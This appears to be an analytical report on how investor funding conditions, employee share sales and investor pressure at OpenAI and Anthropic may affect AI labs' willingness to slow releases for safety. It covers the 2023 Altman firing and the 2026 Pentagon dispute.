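Even so, the clause may put little pressure on OpenAI while the company is doing well. Amazon can buy the shares at any time at the February price of about $688 each. OpenAI's valuation has since risen from $730 billion to $1.25 trillion, so Amazon has good reason to buy without waiting for a milestone. The obligation matters most to OpenAI if its shares fall below $688 and Amazon would rather not buy. That could happen to a lab whose late releases had disappointed investors.

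*OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also put off its listing until 2027 at the earliest. A listing would have obliged Amazon to pay whatever part of the $35 billion was still outstanding, but this evidently wasn't enough to make OpenAI list sooner.

SoftBank and Nvidia each planned to pay $30 billion in three instalments during 2026, and Reuters mentioned no conditions beyond the schedule. OpenAI was still trying to fill its autumn round in December, and the terms of that round are unknown. Tangermann relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had raised less than half of a $30 billion target. A company in that position usually has to offer investors better terms, which could include new conditions.

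### Anthropic's instalments and notes

Amazon and Google can't vote their Anthropic shares. Anthropic says in its prospectus that "strategic business partners" hold most of its non-voting shares, and that a non-voting share generally becomes an ordinary voting share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. So neither company can vote against directors who postpone a release, though both can still hold back money they haven't yet paid.

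In April 2026 Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic at a valuation of $350 billion, and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, Anthropic told Bloomberg (*Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic*, 2026). Contracts that Anthropic filed in October allow Google to make the $30 billion depend on revenue, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Anthropic redacted the figures under a rule for information that a company treats as confidential and considers unimportant to investors.

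Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic in April and could add up to $20 billion if commercial milestones are met, according to the Miami Herald's *Alphabet to invest $40 billion in thriving AI company*, which cites CNBC. Rijo found that the filed contracts link Amazon's funding to units of computing capacity, but those figures are also redacted. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers computing power, so access to it depends on when Amazon delivers, not on Anthropic's launch dates.

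Amazon also lent Anthropic $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The lender has a creditor's claim if the company does badly and can gain as an owner if it does well. The conversion price determines the size of that gain, and Nolan (2026) noted in June that Amazon's conversion terms were undisclosed. Notes like these could penalise a struggling lab, which might have to repay them in cash. Anthropic no longer faces that risk. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) shows that Amazon valued its remaining notes at $42.2 billion at the end of March, several times what it had lent, so it would gain far more from shares than from repayment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, treats the notes as effectively converted already.

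Anthropic's notes to the chipmaker Broadcom cost more the longer they run. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of them in place of rent for chips. They carry 9% annual interest, or 13% during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash. At 9%, $1 billion of rent becomes $1.56 billion after five years, and at 13% it becomes $1.90 billion. The interest builds up whether or not Anthropic has launched anything new, although a full year's interest on all $42 billion would be less than a month of the company's third-quarter revenue.

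### Do any of the conditions concern safety?

OpenAI's best-known funding conditions concern corporate form and listing dates rather than safety, but Google's revenue condition doesn't fit that description.

| Money | What it depends on | How the term became known | Could a slower release lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Nothing; returns capped | OpenAI's announcement | No |
| OpenAI, 2024, $6.6bn | New corporate form in two years | Unnamed sources | No |
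| OpenAI, 2024, further investment | A revenue goal | Unnamed sources | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2025, $20bn of SoftBank's deal | New corporate form by the end of the year | SoftBank's announcement | No |
| OpenAI, 2026, $35bn from Amazon | A listing or secret milestones | Filed contract, partly blacked out | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2026, $30bn from Google | Revenue targets | Anthropic's statement; filed contract, targets blacked out | Yes |
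| Anthropic, 2026, up to $20bn from Amazon | Commercial milestones, computing capacity | Press report; filed contract, figures blacked out | Probably not |

None of the public terms mentions testing, safeguards or a model's release date. Investors could have asked for such conditions to protect themselves, but there is no sign that they did. The blacked-out passages leave some doubt, because the events that release Amazon from paying OpenAI could include a serious accident as easily as a missed launch.

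A revenue target discourages delay most when a lab is close to missing it. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue grows by 13% to 14% a month. If postponing a model stopped that growth for one month, revenue at the end of the quarter would be 12% lower than planned. The lab would then miss a target set 5% below the plan, but it could wait two months and still meet one set 30% below.

The penalty for missing the target would also be much smaller than $30 billion, because Anthropic could sell the same shares to someone else. If other buyers paid 10% less, it would lose $3 billion. Anthropic has been able to sell shares on the stock exchange since November. If Google's later instalments were also priced at a $350 billion valuation, which isn't known, Anthropic would gain by missing the target. Google's condition mattered more in April, when Anthropic was still private and "scrambling"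 for computing capacity, according to the Miami Herald. By October Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, and the listing and accompanying private sale raised almost $118 billion more.

The conditions on corporate form could matter more for safety, even though no release date depended on them. OpenAI's original investors had accepted in writing that the company might sacrifice their returns. Investors in 2024 and 2025 made much of their funding conditional on replacing that arrangement, and afterwards shareholders could keep all the gains from a successful gamble. This changed the incentives behind every later release decision. The restructuring may also have encouraged some caution while it was under way, because an accident in 2025 would have caused problems for a company that needed two attorneys general to approve its plans.

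A listing condition also has mixed effects. A lab preparing to sell shares wants a run of strong quarters, which favours early launches, but it also has to describe its risks in a prospectus and has a strong incentive to avoid an accident in the months before the sale.

Purchase contracts may penalise delay more than any of these conditions. OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion with Microsoft as part of the October 2025 settlement, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. On the day OpenAI signed Amazon's investment, it added $100 billion of spending on Amazon's cloud over eight years, or about $1 billion a month. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. A lab that holds back a new model can use the computers to run older models or do the extra testing, but it has to keep paying for them while the revenue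 it expected from the new model is late.

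## Do employee share sales make it harder to slow down?

Only a lab's staff can see how thorough the testing behind a launch was. If they think it was poor, they can argue, resign or go public, but they can't do much by voting. Anthropic says in its prospectus that a company its co-founders own holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and that a class of stock for employees carries a vote on only a few questions. So it matters whether staff will speak up when many of them have much of their wealth in the lab's shares.

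### From grant to cash

The shares a lab grants a new employee vest over time, so the employee earns the right to keep them by staying. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher, said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that nothing vests in the first six months at Anthropic.

Wilson (2026) points out in *AI liquidity* that staff at a private company may owe tax on vested shares before they can raise the cash to pay it. A tender offer solves this temporarily. The company sets a price and a limit per person, and all eligible staff sell at once. Until the sale, each of them has a direct interest in the price.

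After a listing, a lock-up, which is an agreement by existing holders not to sell for a set period, delays most of the selling.

### The sales so far

Early staff and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold about $14 billion of shares in the five years to June 2026, according to an estimate by The Information that Wilson cites. OpenAI's staff accounted for more than $9 billion of that, in at least eight sales.

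The largest of those sales came in October 2025, when current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to outside investors at a valuation of $500 billion, up from $300 billion that spring (Ghaffary, 2025, *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX*). More than 600 people sold shares, which they had to have held for at least two years. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, together roughly a third of the total. OpenAI had tripled that maximum from $10 million because investors asked it to, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*.

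In August 2026 OpenAI staff sold about $7 billion more in shares at a valuation of $852 billion. This time OpenAI bought the shares with its own money, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. The $7 billion was nearly two-thirds of the $11 billion that OpenAI had raised by November in the round it was struggling to fill. A lab that spends its cash on staff shares needs to raise money again sooner.

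Anthropic held its first employee share sale in May 2025. In February 2026 it was planning another at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). By mid-April investors were offering to invest at a valuation of $800 billion or more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026).

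Anyone who sold in these offers soon had reason to regret it:

| Staff sale | Valuation | Valuation at the next funding round, before new money | What $1m of the shares sold would then have fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | about $60bn | $170bn (September 2025) | about $2.8m |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500bn | $730bn (February 2026) | about $1.5m |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | $350bn | $900bn (May 2026) | about $2.4m |
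| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852bn | about $1.25tn (November 2026) | about $1.5m |

A tender offer doesn't end an employee's interest in the share price, because most of the people who could sell kept a good deal of their stock. In October 2025 OpenAI let staff sell more than $10 billion of shares, and they sold $6.6 billion. A person close to the deal told Ghaffary that this could be a sign of confidence in the company. In July 2026 Anthropic's shares implied a valuation of $1.2 trillion on the secondary market, and *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reported that almost nobody was willing to sell.

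The November listing allowed much larger sales. On the first day of trading, directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees, but not the co-founders, could sell up to 315 million shares, worth $26 billion at the offer price of $83. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) notes that outsiders don't know how many of them sold. The filing limited the group to 10% of its locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). If the 315 million shares are that 10%, the group holds over 3 billion shares, worth around $260 billion at the offer price.

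Further batches, which include other holders' shares, can be sold from 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. The largest, 1.7 billion shares, follows on the second full trading day after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. Many people at Anthropic therefore have a personal reason to want a good fourth quarter and no bad news before the report.

### Why a coming sale might keep people quiet

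The average seller in OpenAI's October 2025 share sale received a little under $11 million. If a researcher had gone public that September with a complaint about testing, and buyers had cut their price by 5%, the average seller would have lost about $550,000, and all sellers together $330 million. Nearly all of that loss would have fallen on the researcher's colleagues. Even someone who doesn't care about money might hesitate to do that to several hundred people they work with.

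This applies mainly to public criticism. Colleagues lose no money from a private objection unless it delays a launch that buyers are counting on, in which case they may lose a lot. The worry has a precedent, since an OpenAI staff share sale was pending when the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

Stein's model gives a rough idea of how the size of a share sale affects the few executives who set launch dates. If they expect to sell a fifth of their shares instead of a tenth, the most they would give up next year to show one more dollar now rises from $1.83 to $2.75.

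*Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is concerned that the financial incentives make it harder to retain people who are committed to the mission. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former employees and two people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. But Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and a company growing that fast might lose some of its culture even if it paid only in cash.

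The sales also help labs keep staff, including safety staff, which safety advocates could welcome. When OpenAI was arranging its October 2025 sale, Meta was offering researchers nine-figure pay packages. If employees can't sell their shares, a lab loses them to companies where they can.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

For several years OpenAI had a much more direct hold on people who left. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that departing employees had to sign very restrictive exit documents quickly or face losing shares they had already earned, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024). The agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for life. Even acknowledging that it existed was a breach, according to the Vox passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. In two cases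 that Vox reviewed, the long, complex documents expired after seven days.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. According to Windows Central, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote in a leaked memo that his team had caught the problem about a month earlier. OpenAI then said it would drop the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and release former staff from bans they had already signed.

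Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign. Time valued the shares he risked losing at about $2 million, and he estimated they were about 85% of his family's net worth. If OpenAI's account is right, he would have kept them anyway, but he couldn't have known that when he refused. He and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed a letter arguing that AI labs have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and that staff need a protected right to warn the public.

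The critics' best evidence is that the link between equity and silence was in writing. It is much harder to know how many people it silenced, because anyone who signed couldn't mention having done so. Someone who left quietly in those years may have been content, indifferent or bound by what they signed.

OpenAI also had a milder form of influence over staff, because it decided how much each person could sell. In a tender offer at the end of 2024, eligible current staff could each sell up to $10 million of shares, while former staff were guaranteed only $2 million, according to Fortune (2024). An employee with $10 million of shares to sell who was considering resigning over safety had a clear reason to wait until after the sale.

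A listing removes this lever, because once the lock-up ends, an Anthropic critic can sell on the exchange at the same price as everybody else. OpenAI's staff will depend on company-run sales until it lists, which won't happen before 2027. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, told Roytburg (2026) in *'I'm just stuck'* that he couldn't sell his $700,000 of shares until some time after a listing. He had just said publicly that the labs were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell when they could, though he suspected that most of them preferred not to think about the question. Holding shares he couldn't sell didn't stop him from criticising the valuations, but his complaint was about money rather than safety.

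### What money in the bank allows

Wealth can also make people braver. An employee who has sold $5 million of shares can resign without worrying about the rent, and that money no longer depends on the company's reputation. On this view, employees have a financial reason not to slow the company down in the months before a sale, and the sale removes it.

Coxon is the most prominent recent case. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and accused both companies of racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, 2026). He left after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

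His case complicates both arguments. He evidently thought, as the critics do, that shares would have made him a less believable witness. But the prospect of those shares didn't stop him from leaving, and the OpenAI equity he still owned may have made leaving easier. He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety. He feared that the pressure to race would make it skip steps, but he blamed this on rivalry, including what he called excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, and didn't blame his colleagues' shares.

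Other staff spoke up without leaving. The day after Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. He also said that the risk from current models was low, and he wasn't asking Anthropic to hold back a product. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), he spoke a few weeks before the prospectus was due, about the worst moment for anyone hoping for a high share price.

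In late July, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic jointly called on the US to control the pace of AI development, according to a headline listed beside 李's *IPO前再套现*, an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI's $7 billion share sale followed about two weeks later. A rule that binds every lab probably costs a shareholder less than a delay at their own lab alone, because rivals can't use the time to take its customers. Signing such an appeal is therefore weaker evidence of independence than opposing a particular launch.

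Departures also have a downside for safety. By Kokotajlo's count in Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on long-term risks had left within a few months as of August 2024. Their shares didn't keep them there. But if wealth lets the most worried people leave, those who remain to debate the next launch will be less worried on average. A worried employee who stays can keep raising objections in release meetings, long after a resignation would have left the news.

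### Giving the money away

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Other employees have committed to donate shares that could be worth billions, and the company says it will match those gifts, according to Fortune (2026). The pledges matter most for the co-founders, who have far more say over launch dates than anyone else. Fore put Amodei's fortune at about $14 billion before the listing, so he would keep nearly $3 billion.

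Pledges are good evidence that the donors didn't join the lab to get rich, but pledging doesn't make them indifferent to the share price and may make them care about it more. Another million changes little for someone who already has $10 million to spend on themselves, while someone who funds malaria nets or safety research can use the hundredth million almost as well as the first. A committed donor therefore has reason to care about the price long after an ordinary millionaire would have stopped, and may sincerely believe that a higher valuation does more good.

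Anthropic also tries to screen for people who would accept a loss. In interviews it reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Fore quotes one candidate on an anonymous workplace forum who admitted answering that they would not be happy.

Asking the question shows that Anthropic's leaders take the problem seriously, but it's probably a weak filter. Some candidates pay more than $4,000 for coaching, and the answer Anthropic wants is easy to guess. It's also easy to say yes before owning any shares, and the same person may find it harder five years later with $20 million in shares.

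### What would settle it

All of this evidence is anecdotal, and most of it comes from people who chose to speak publicly. Someone who kept quiet until a sale closed wouldn't appear in any of these articles.

OpenAI's two-year holding rule allows a better comparison. In October 2025, some staff had held their shares for just over two years, while others were a few weeks short. The two groups had probably joined at about the same time and done similar work, but only the first could sell up to $30 million in shares. If expecting a sale discourages people from raising safety objections, the first group should have raised fewer than the second in the summer of 2025. If having the cash makes people more willing to object, the first group should have raised more in the year after the sale. Anthropic's share release dates this winter allow a similar before-and-after comparison, though a model launch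 in the same weeks would make the results harder to interpret.

Researchers could compile data on resignations and open-letter signatures from public sources. Resignations alone would be misleading, because people also leave after a payout to start companies or retire. The most informative measure would be how many objections staff raised inside the lab before each launch, but only the labs could supply that data.

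## What have investors asked of labs when safety cost money?

Investors, like staff, usually raise objections in private, but two disputes at labs became so public that reporters, and later a court, learned what investors had asked for. In November 2023, OpenAI's investors wanted the company to reinstate its dismissed chief executive, and in early 2026, some Anthropic investors wanted the company to resolve its dispute with the Pentagon.

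### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI voted to dismiss Sam Altman. They gave little explanation beyond saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an academic; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

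Investors had no vote on the matter. Most of OpenAI's venture capital backers had bought in that April at a valuation of $29 billion, according to *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023). They got a share of OpenAI's capped profits but no control. By November the investment looked excellent, because the venture firm Thrive Capital was about to lead another purchase of staff shares at a valuation of $86 billion. *How Joshua Kushner created a VC powerhouse with Thrive Capital* (Beltran, 2023) put Thrive's earlier investment at nearly $130 million. At the new price it was worth about $385 million.

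Staff also had a lot to lose. The Information reported that Thrive's group planned to buy up to $1 billion of shares, and possibly more. Spread evenly over OpenAI's 770 employees, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each. The Information also reported that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to collapse or go through at a lower valuation.

That weekend some investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power, according to a Forbes report cited by Fortune (2023). On Monday Tong, Hu and Godoy reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*, that investors were working with legal advisers. One of Mathews' sources believed that several firms would contribute to protect their investment. Altman returned before any investor sued.

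Some investors took a gentler approach. When OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, first called Thrive's founder, Joshua Kushner, he expected a panicked shareholder. Kushner instead asked how he could help, and the two spoke around the clock for five days. Beltran took this account from a flattering profile, but it illustrates how an investor can be closely involved without making demands.

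Microsoft had far more power than the venture firms, because it had invested $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computers. On Sunday night its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Nadella later testified that he had wanted to reassure Microsoft's customers and to keep the two from founding a new company or joining Google or Elon Musk, Courthouse News reported. Microsoft's interests differed from those of the venture firms, which would have owned shares in a company with hardly any employees if the staff had moved to Microsoft.

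By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories complained that the board had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission" (Neowin, *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*). Sutskever later confirmed under oath that Toner had said something like this, even more bluntly. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this wasn't one of them (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

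On Tuesday Altman and Microsoft's executives exchanged text messages about who should sit on a new board. GeekWire published the names after they came out in court. Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. He testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. When a lawyer asked why none of them had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem, and that he wanted directors mature enough to make sure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

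Late that night Altman got his job back. The share sale went ahead at the same $86 billion valuation, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified in 2026 that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Microsoft and the staff seem to have influenced the outcome more than the venture firms did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls Microsoft and the staff "superstakeholders", meaning suppliers and workers whom a company has given a large stake in its future profits. On this account, OpenAI had protected its board from ordinary shareholders but left it exposed to superstakeholders, who had the same financial interest and much more leverage.

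The staff's motives are harder to judge. Toner emphasised the coming share sale and said that employees feared retaliation if they opposed Altman. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Sutskever changed sides and voted to reinstate Altman because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. He testified that he hadn't worried about his own shares. Mira Murati, the technology chief, had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she too wanted him to remain because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). Employees may have feared for their colleagues, their work and their money at the same time, and we can't tell from their signatures which mattered most.

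### Was safety the board's reason?

Early press reports attributed the board's dismissal of Altman to concerns that he underestimated the technology's dangers. His temporary successor, Emmett Shear, denied this, according to Gulf News. If the board had dismissed Altman for releasing models too quickly, the episode would be the clearest case on record of investors overturning a safety decision.

At least one investor responded as if the reports were true. Vinod Khosla, an early backer, wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have set back AI's benefits to the world. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about dangerous AI. No other named investor made a statement attacking caution itself during the crisis. The others wanted a successful chief executive back, as investors in almost any company would.

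Toner said in December 2023 that the board fired Sam Altman over a lack of trust, not AI safety, and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Robison, 2023, in *One of the two female OpenAI board members*). After dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents, the law firm WilmerHale similarly found that the decision didn't arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. However, a committee of the new board had commissioned the review, and OpenAI published only a summary.

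Later evidence makes the distinction less clear. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter (Gizmodo, 2024). In a 52-page memo to the outside directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence".

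One section of the memo was about GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI announced in early November 2023. It alleged that Altman had misled Murati about what OpenAI's lawyer thought of the company's deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Sutskever heard this from Murati and never checked it with the lawyer. Asked two years later whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, Sutskever replied that in hindsight he hadn't known.

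McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure was meant "to resist pressure from investors", but it only worked if managers kept the board informed. This fits both Toner's account and the memo. The directors dismissed Altman because they didn't believe him, including about safety. Investors therefore helped to remove directors who could have delayed a product, rather than overruling a decision to delay one. There's no sign that the directors' role in safety came up when Microsoft discussed their replacements.

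Most of this testimony comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which each side picked the passages that helped its case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a federal court dismissed the suit in May 2026 after a jury trial and that Musk planned to appeal.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The dispute began when the Pentagon later demanded that AI companies allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved.

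In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He wrote that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a complete picture of anyone's life. Autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, he wrote, but current models aren't reliable enough to control them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability, and it had declined. The weapons limit is a safety decision in the sense of choosing who may use a model and with what safeguards, while the surveillance limit has more to do with civil liberties.

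Amodei published this refusal on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own classified contract with the Pentagon that day and said it contained the same two limits.

Losing the contract itself would have cost Anthropic about 1% of its annual revenue. The designation was a much bigger threat. Hegseth said it would force every government contractor to stop using Claude anywhere in its business, though Anthropic disputed that he had the authority to do this. Business customers brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and the company was in the middle of an employee share sale and widely expected to go public.

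The original report of investor pressure is Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (4 March 2026), based on interviews with seven people. Investors told Anthropic's executives that they supported the company but wanted it to find a solution with the Pentagon. Some used contacts in the administration to try to calm the dispute. Several were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

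The next day Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, published interviews with six people who had invested in Anthropic. Together with Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, these reports show a wide range of views:

| Investor | What they did or said | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
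| Lightspeed and Iconiq (venture firms) | Spoke to executives and to other investors about possible solutions | Wanted a settlement | Reuters |
| Jacques Tohme, Amerocap | "Did not agree" with Anthropic's position | Against the refusal | Mathews |
| J.D. Russell, Alpha Funds | Respected the two limits, but said US adversaries faced far fewer constraints; expected little financial harm | Mostly critical | Mathews |
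| Amazon | Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side in a meeting with Hegseth | Silent in public | Albergotti |
| Alberto Emprin, 3LB Seed Capital | Published an essay supporting Amodei | For the refusal | Mathews |
| Patrick Hable, 3 Comma Capital | Expected a net gain, and thought Amodei was right even if it turned out to be a loss | For the refusal | Mathews |

The investors who spoke most freely were probably among the least influential. Anthropic had roughly 270 investors, and small firms like Hable's have little say compared with Amazon. The larger investors acted through phone calls and meetings that the public heard about only because someone told a reporter.

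None of these reports describes an investor asking Anthropic to drop either limit. But the Pentagon had said it would contract only with companies that dropped them, so a settlement required either the Pentagon or Anthropic to give way. Investors who wanted a settlement may have hoped for a change of tone or a compromise on the limits.

Some investors also made a commercial argument for standing firm, telling Reuters that Amodei couldn't be seen to give in without alienating a core group of employees and the many consumers who had started using Claude because of his stance. Claude had just become the most-downloaded free app in Apple's store. These investors valued the safeguard partly because customers and staff did, so their support would last only as long as the publicity.

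A trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote to the administration on 4 March that it was "concerned" about the designation. The letter didn't name Anthropic. The group's members had an interest in opposing a penalty that the government could use against any of them, whatever they thought about autonomous weapons.

Anthropic kept both limits and sued the government. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, though a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

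Despite the dispute, Anthropic raised $65 billion twelve weeks after the Reuters report, at about two and a half times February's valuation. Iconiq co-led the round, Lightspeed took part, and Amazon put in $5 billion it had already promised. Anthropic's run-rate revenue had risen from $19 billion to $47 billion in the meantime.

Anthropic's valuation per dollar of run-rate revenue fell between the two rounds, but it had been falling since 2024, so the fall doesn't show that investors penalised the company over the dispute. The higher valuation doesn't show that they rewarded it for refusing, either, because its revenue alone was reason enough to buy. Anthropic's announcement quoted four of the new round's lead investors. Neil Mehta of Greenoaks praised the company's mission, but none of the four mentioned safety.

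### Investors who bought safety, and investors who fight safety rules

Some people did buy Anthropic shares because of its concern for safety. One investor told Mathews that at a dinner in 2023, when Amodei was raising $750 million, he "contorted" as he spoke about the risks of AI and was visibly frightened. The investor was impressed, and believed that language models would never succeed unless people could trust them. That is a self-interested reason to value safety, and it would lead an investor to favour making products reliable over, for example, withholding a model that customers already want.

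Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent years funding research on the risks of advanced AI before he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for every lab to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded, organised the letter.

Tallinn's signature meant more than praise for Anthropic's values, because a pause would have slowed a company he partly owned. But he was asking everyone to pause, which would have set Anthropic back less than stopping alone. The labs didn't pause, and Anthropic went on to raise many times what Tallinn's round had brought in, mostly from investors with more ordinary financial motives.

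Other investors have spent money opposing rules that would require caution. In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm Andreessen Horowitz had invested in OpenAI, published his Techno-Optimist Manifesto, which listed "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "existential risk" among the names of a campaign against technology and argued that slowing AI down would cost lives. In August 2025 his firm helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political campaign groups with more than $100 million in commitments, which opposes state AI laws it considers too restrictive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was another main backer.

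Donations on that scale are better evidence of what investors want than a manifesto is. The donors argue that a patchwork of state laws would hurt American companies, especially small ones, and help China. A venture firm that owns parts of many start-ups would also bear some of the cost of those laws at each one, so it has a financial reason to oppose them too. It is difficult to describe the campaign as investors pushing a reluctant lab, because Brockman, one of OpenAI's own leaders, was involved and wanted the same thing.

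David Sacks, a venture investor who became President Trump's top AI adviser, objected to Anthropic's support for regulation on other grounds. In October 2025 he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write rules that suit an established company and burden its smaller rivals. If Sacks is right, supporting safety rules helps protect Anthropic's valuation, and its investors should welcome that support. However, he was speaking for a government in conflict with the company.

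### Votes at listed companies

Shareholders of a listed company can put a request to a vote, and the results reveal the views of investors who never talk to reporters. One of the first such votes on AI was at Microsoft in December 2023, about two weeks after Altman's return. Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, wanted Microsoft to report on the risk that generative AI would spread misinformation, and about 21% of the votes supported the proposal. In February 2024, about 37% of votes at Apple supported a proposal by the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, for a report on how the company used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. A similar proposal at Netflix that June won about 43%.

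These are large minorities for proposals that the companies' boards opposed. But the shareholders were voting for reports, which cost a trillion-dollar company almost nothing, and didn't have to choose between more testing and an earlier launch. The proposals also dealt with misinformation and ethical guidelines, which are quite different from the dangers that worried Tallinn.

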